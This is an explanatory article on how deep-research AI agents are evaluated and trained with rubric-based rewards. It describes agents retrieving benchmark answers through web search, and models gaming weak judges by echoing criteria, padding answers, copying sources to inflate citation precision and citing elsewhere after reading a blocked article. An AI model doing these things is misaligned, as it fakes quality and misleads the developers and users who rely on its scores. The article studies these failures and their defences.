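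Suppose the original wins 14 times, ties 4 times and loses twice. If we ignore the ties, a judge choosing at random would do that well only about once in 500 tests. A result of 8 wins, 4 ties and 8 losses would give no sign that the judge had noticed anything.

Four examples of each flaw are too few to measure an exact detection rate, but they can reveal a type of flaw the evaluator consistently misses. If it accepts all four false claims that their cited pages support, it is probably checking only those pages, and the assessor needs to add a separate search of other sources to check whether claims are true.

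## How scores rise without better reports

An evaluator can catch every planted error and still give misleading scores. The agent may have found the answer key online, or its developers may have trained it on the same kind of scores the evaluator gives.

### When the agent finds the answers

Developers often publish a benchmark's questions, criteria and reference reports so that others can repeat the test, and an agent with web search can find them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched agents' logs for three kinds of leak:

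- **A link to the benchmark.** The search results include the benchmark's own files or a site that hosts exam questions. Software matches the addresses against a list.
- **The question.** The agent opens a page containing the question or the passage it came from. Software measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share.
- **The answer.** The page also gives the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro reads the page and decides whether it does.

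When tested on six sets of medical questions, Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answers to about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that exam sites have copied widely, and to 8% or fewer in each of the other sets. On MedMCQA, 19% of its provisional answers were right just before it found the answer, and 79% were right one turn later.

The effect on total scores was smaller. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated that scores were inflated by up to 4% on 149 questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where no benchmark link turned up (20.8%). But the agent retrieved the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most about two points to its score. On another set of 100 questions, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question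 and the answer for 60 of them, but it had little to gain because it scored 97% without search and 99% with it.

Copying an answer is easier on a multiple-choice test than in a research report, which has no single answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests on financial reports, the title of the expert report behind a task appeared in 5.4% of 980 runs, with no detectable gain in score. However, their checklists combine many expert reports, so finding one helps less than it would if a single article supplied every criterion.

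### Blocking the source article

*DeepResearch Bench II* takes each task's criteria from a single article, which agents may not consult. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, a criterion scores −1 instead of earning a point if the sentence that meets it cites the blocked article. Copying from the article openly is therefore worse than omitting the material, but an agent that reads the article and cites something else keeps the point. An evaluator can detect this only from a log of the pages the agent opened, and commercial agents usually provide just the report and its links.

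Blocking an article is fair only if an agent can find the same facts elsewhere. When Meituan, the company behind LongCat, builds training tasks from articles, its software searches for other pages that support each factual criterion and keeps only the criteria that those pages fully support.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing agents in an isolated collection of documents, but the collection must exclude the sources used to write the questions. Valyu's agent appears to search curated sources such as PubMed. Its searches returned no answers to the 100 exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on questions written from PubMed articles.

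### How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. With a rubric, one training step works like this:

1. A person or a model writes weighted criteria for a question.
2. The model in training writes several reports on that question.
3. A judge marks every report against every criterion.
4. Software combines the verdicts into a weighted score, for example with the formula that *ResearchRubrics* uses. This score is the report's reward.
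5. Software subtracts the group's average reward from each report's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
6. Training makes the choices in above-average reports more likely and those in below-average reports less likely.

Suppose four reports on phone bans earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so their normalized scores are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The model learns to write more like the first report, but the score doesn't show why that report did better. It may have weighed the evidence well or mentioned primary schools in an unsupported sentence.

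### What a model can learn instead of research

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to questions from a different benchmark. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's scores climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, Claude's scores dropped from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every science answer reached the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

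A weak judge explains part of this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models recheck the criteria that a training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training on medical questions. The judge made three mistakes about equally often: it accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answers never stated, and accepted answers that covered the right topic but lacked the specific claim.

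Because of the last mistake, a sentence can earn credit by echoing a criterion. If the criterion requires a report to explain why studies of phone bans disagree, "Findings differ between groups of pupils" might pass without explaining the disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to persuade the judge.

With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. But a good judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

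This may be because the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain, and under 9% on checking facts or avoiding faults. The evidence is correlational, and judges without a rubric may dislike long answers. But the number of incorrect claims also rose during training.

Citation scores invite other shortcuts. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, give the example of copying retrieved text word for word, which raises citation precision because a copied sentence always matches its source. If the reward is the number of citations that hold up, adding more of them pays off even when most are bad. Suppose a report doubles in length and in citations:

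| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Citations | 30 | 60 |
| Citation precision | 80% | 50% |
| Supported citations | 24 | 30 |
| Unsupported citations | 6 | 30 |
| Supported citations per 1,000 words | 8 | 5 |

If a report goes from 24 supported citations out of 30 to 30 out of 60, its count of effective citations rises by a quarter, while its unsupported citations increase fivefold, from six to 30. If the original 30 citations are unchanged, only six of the 30 new ones are supported. The LongCat report therefore advises giving a report's length alongside any count of effective citations.

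### Better rubrics for training

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter research agent whose grading criteria change during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 searches the web on each question and writes a first set of criteria. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's latest answers and adds criteria that reward useful new findings or penalise bad behaviour, such as copying. Software then drops any added criterion that gives every answer the same score, and keeps the ones whose scores vary most between answers.

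This training raised DR Tulu's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's agent (64.9). Only about two points of that gain came from using changing criteria instead of a fixed set. Shao and colleagues also showed how misleading a single benchmark can be in a shorter experiment, where they trained an early version with fixed criteria for 500 steps on questions about scientific literature.

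| Criteria used in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for every question | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Written from a model's memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written after a web search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

Every version gained at least seven points on ScholarQA-CS2, which also uses questions about scientific literature. On the other benchmarks, no version gained more than half a point, and most scores fell.

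Mei and colleagues use an agent that researches a question before writing its criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. When GPT-5 wrote the criteria, the model scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on *DeepResearch Bench*, beating the best rival of its size by 3.8 and 3.2 points. DR Tulu was one of those rivals, so it scored at most 69.9 and 39.8 in their tests. Shao and colleagues report higher scores for DR Tulu than for Mei and colleagues' model, at 75.7 and 45.4. Mei and colleagues used a simulated search tool, so it's unclear from the published figures which method is better.

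Criteria can also come from human preferences. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports. The researchers then trained a model to write criteria, rewarding it when its criteria scored the experts' preferred report higher. On new pairs, the criteria did so 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for criteria written by GPT-5. Experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. Training Tongyi DeepResearch with the learned criteria raised its *DeepResearch Bench* score from 41.8 to 49.3, while training it with GPT-5's criteria raised the score to 43.4.

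Neither figure shows that the reports became more accurate. The *DeepResearch Bench* score does not measure whether sources support the claims. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors or disorderly citations before the experts saw them, so the experts' preferences contain little information about those faults.

### LongCat's scores and the choice of judge

In September 2026, Meituan published results for LongCat-DeepResearch and three commercial agents. GPT-5.5 scored the systems on the first two benchmarks in the table, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them on the third.

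| Agent (September 2026) | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 55.3 | 51.4 | 79.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55.0 | 47.2 | 74.2 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.4 | 48.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 50.2 | 46.7 | 64.9 |

LongCat's lead of 0.3 points on *DeepResearch Bench* is smaller than the effect of changing the judge. The September 2026 leaderboard, which uses GPT-5.5 as judge, scores the 2025 agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI about a point higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If the reports are the same ones, their scores rose without any change to the text. The gap between judges can be much larger. In the tests on financial reports, one judge's scores averaged 8 points lower than another's, although the two ranked ten agents in nearly the same order.

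The totals also provide little information about LongCat's citations. Meituan's team did not report results from FACT, the benchmark's citation check. On *ResearchRubrics*, LongCat scored 65.0 for citation quality, below Claude's 67.3.

During development, the team compared designs on subsets of *DeepResearch Bench II* and *ResearchRubrics* that it had already inspected, and the scores in the table cover the full sets, including those questions. The team also found that a higher score doesn't always reflect a better report. After one round of editing, the judge gave a report credit for facts about metal forming, most of which were already in the unedited draft.

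### Defences and the evidence for them

Yang and colleagues hid a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut worked every time. With about half the criteria hidden, Claude's average mark late in training was 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science questions, and 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical ones. Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all criteria were visible. Stopping near step 200 would have preserved more of the score, but a developer can only do that by tracking quality with something other than the training judge's marks.

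Another defence, *RubricArmor* (2026), repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives credit for rubric criteria only if the final answer is correct. Without that condition, the model increasingly listed likely answers from the text, and its average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1. A research report rarely has one correct answer, but an evaluator could similarly refuse credit for any point that lacks a supporting source.

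Tongyi's agent found the answers to about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent set, compared with a quarter of those in MedMCQA. Papers and forums soon reproduce new questions, though. Keeping questions private or writing new ones for each round takes more work but protects them for longer.

Testing with a different judge from the one used in training has the strongest evidence, since a second judge detected the declines that the training judge missed. The second judge should also compare some reports without the rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues' three strong judges detected what the rubric had left out only when they worked without it.

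**Random human audits** have less direct evidence behind them. In the financial tests, the first author labelled 300 checklist verdicts without seeing the judges' answers, and agreed with one judge on 74% of them and the other on 72%. The sample contained more disputed verdicts than usual, so these rates probably understate typical agreement. No experiment has yet shown that audits stop a model from exploiting its judge, but even a small audit can expose the problem. If a tenth of the criteria that a judge accepts are unmet, a person who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

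### Where the gains appear to be real

Early training often helps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the two judges' scores rose together for roughly the first 200 steps and then diverged.

A gain on criteria that weren't used in training is encouraging but not conclusive. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical models on HealthBench, which uses such criteria, written by physicians. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training, while the one trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain. Yet judges without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers on HealthBench. This may be partly because HealthBench gives most of its weight to what an answer should contain.

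Questions with known answers are a better test, because padding can't make a wrong answer correct. The rubric stage of DR Tulu's training used only questions that call for long answers, but the model's average score on three sets of short factual questions rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Most of that gain came from WebWalkerQA, where its score rose from 31.9% to 39.0%.

DR Tulu also did well on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants. It beat the model it was built from, which had the same search tools, at finding the right facts, supporting its citations and relating its sources to one another. Some of that improvement came from an earlier stage of training, in which it imitated GPT-5's research. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still found more of the facts the experts had listed.
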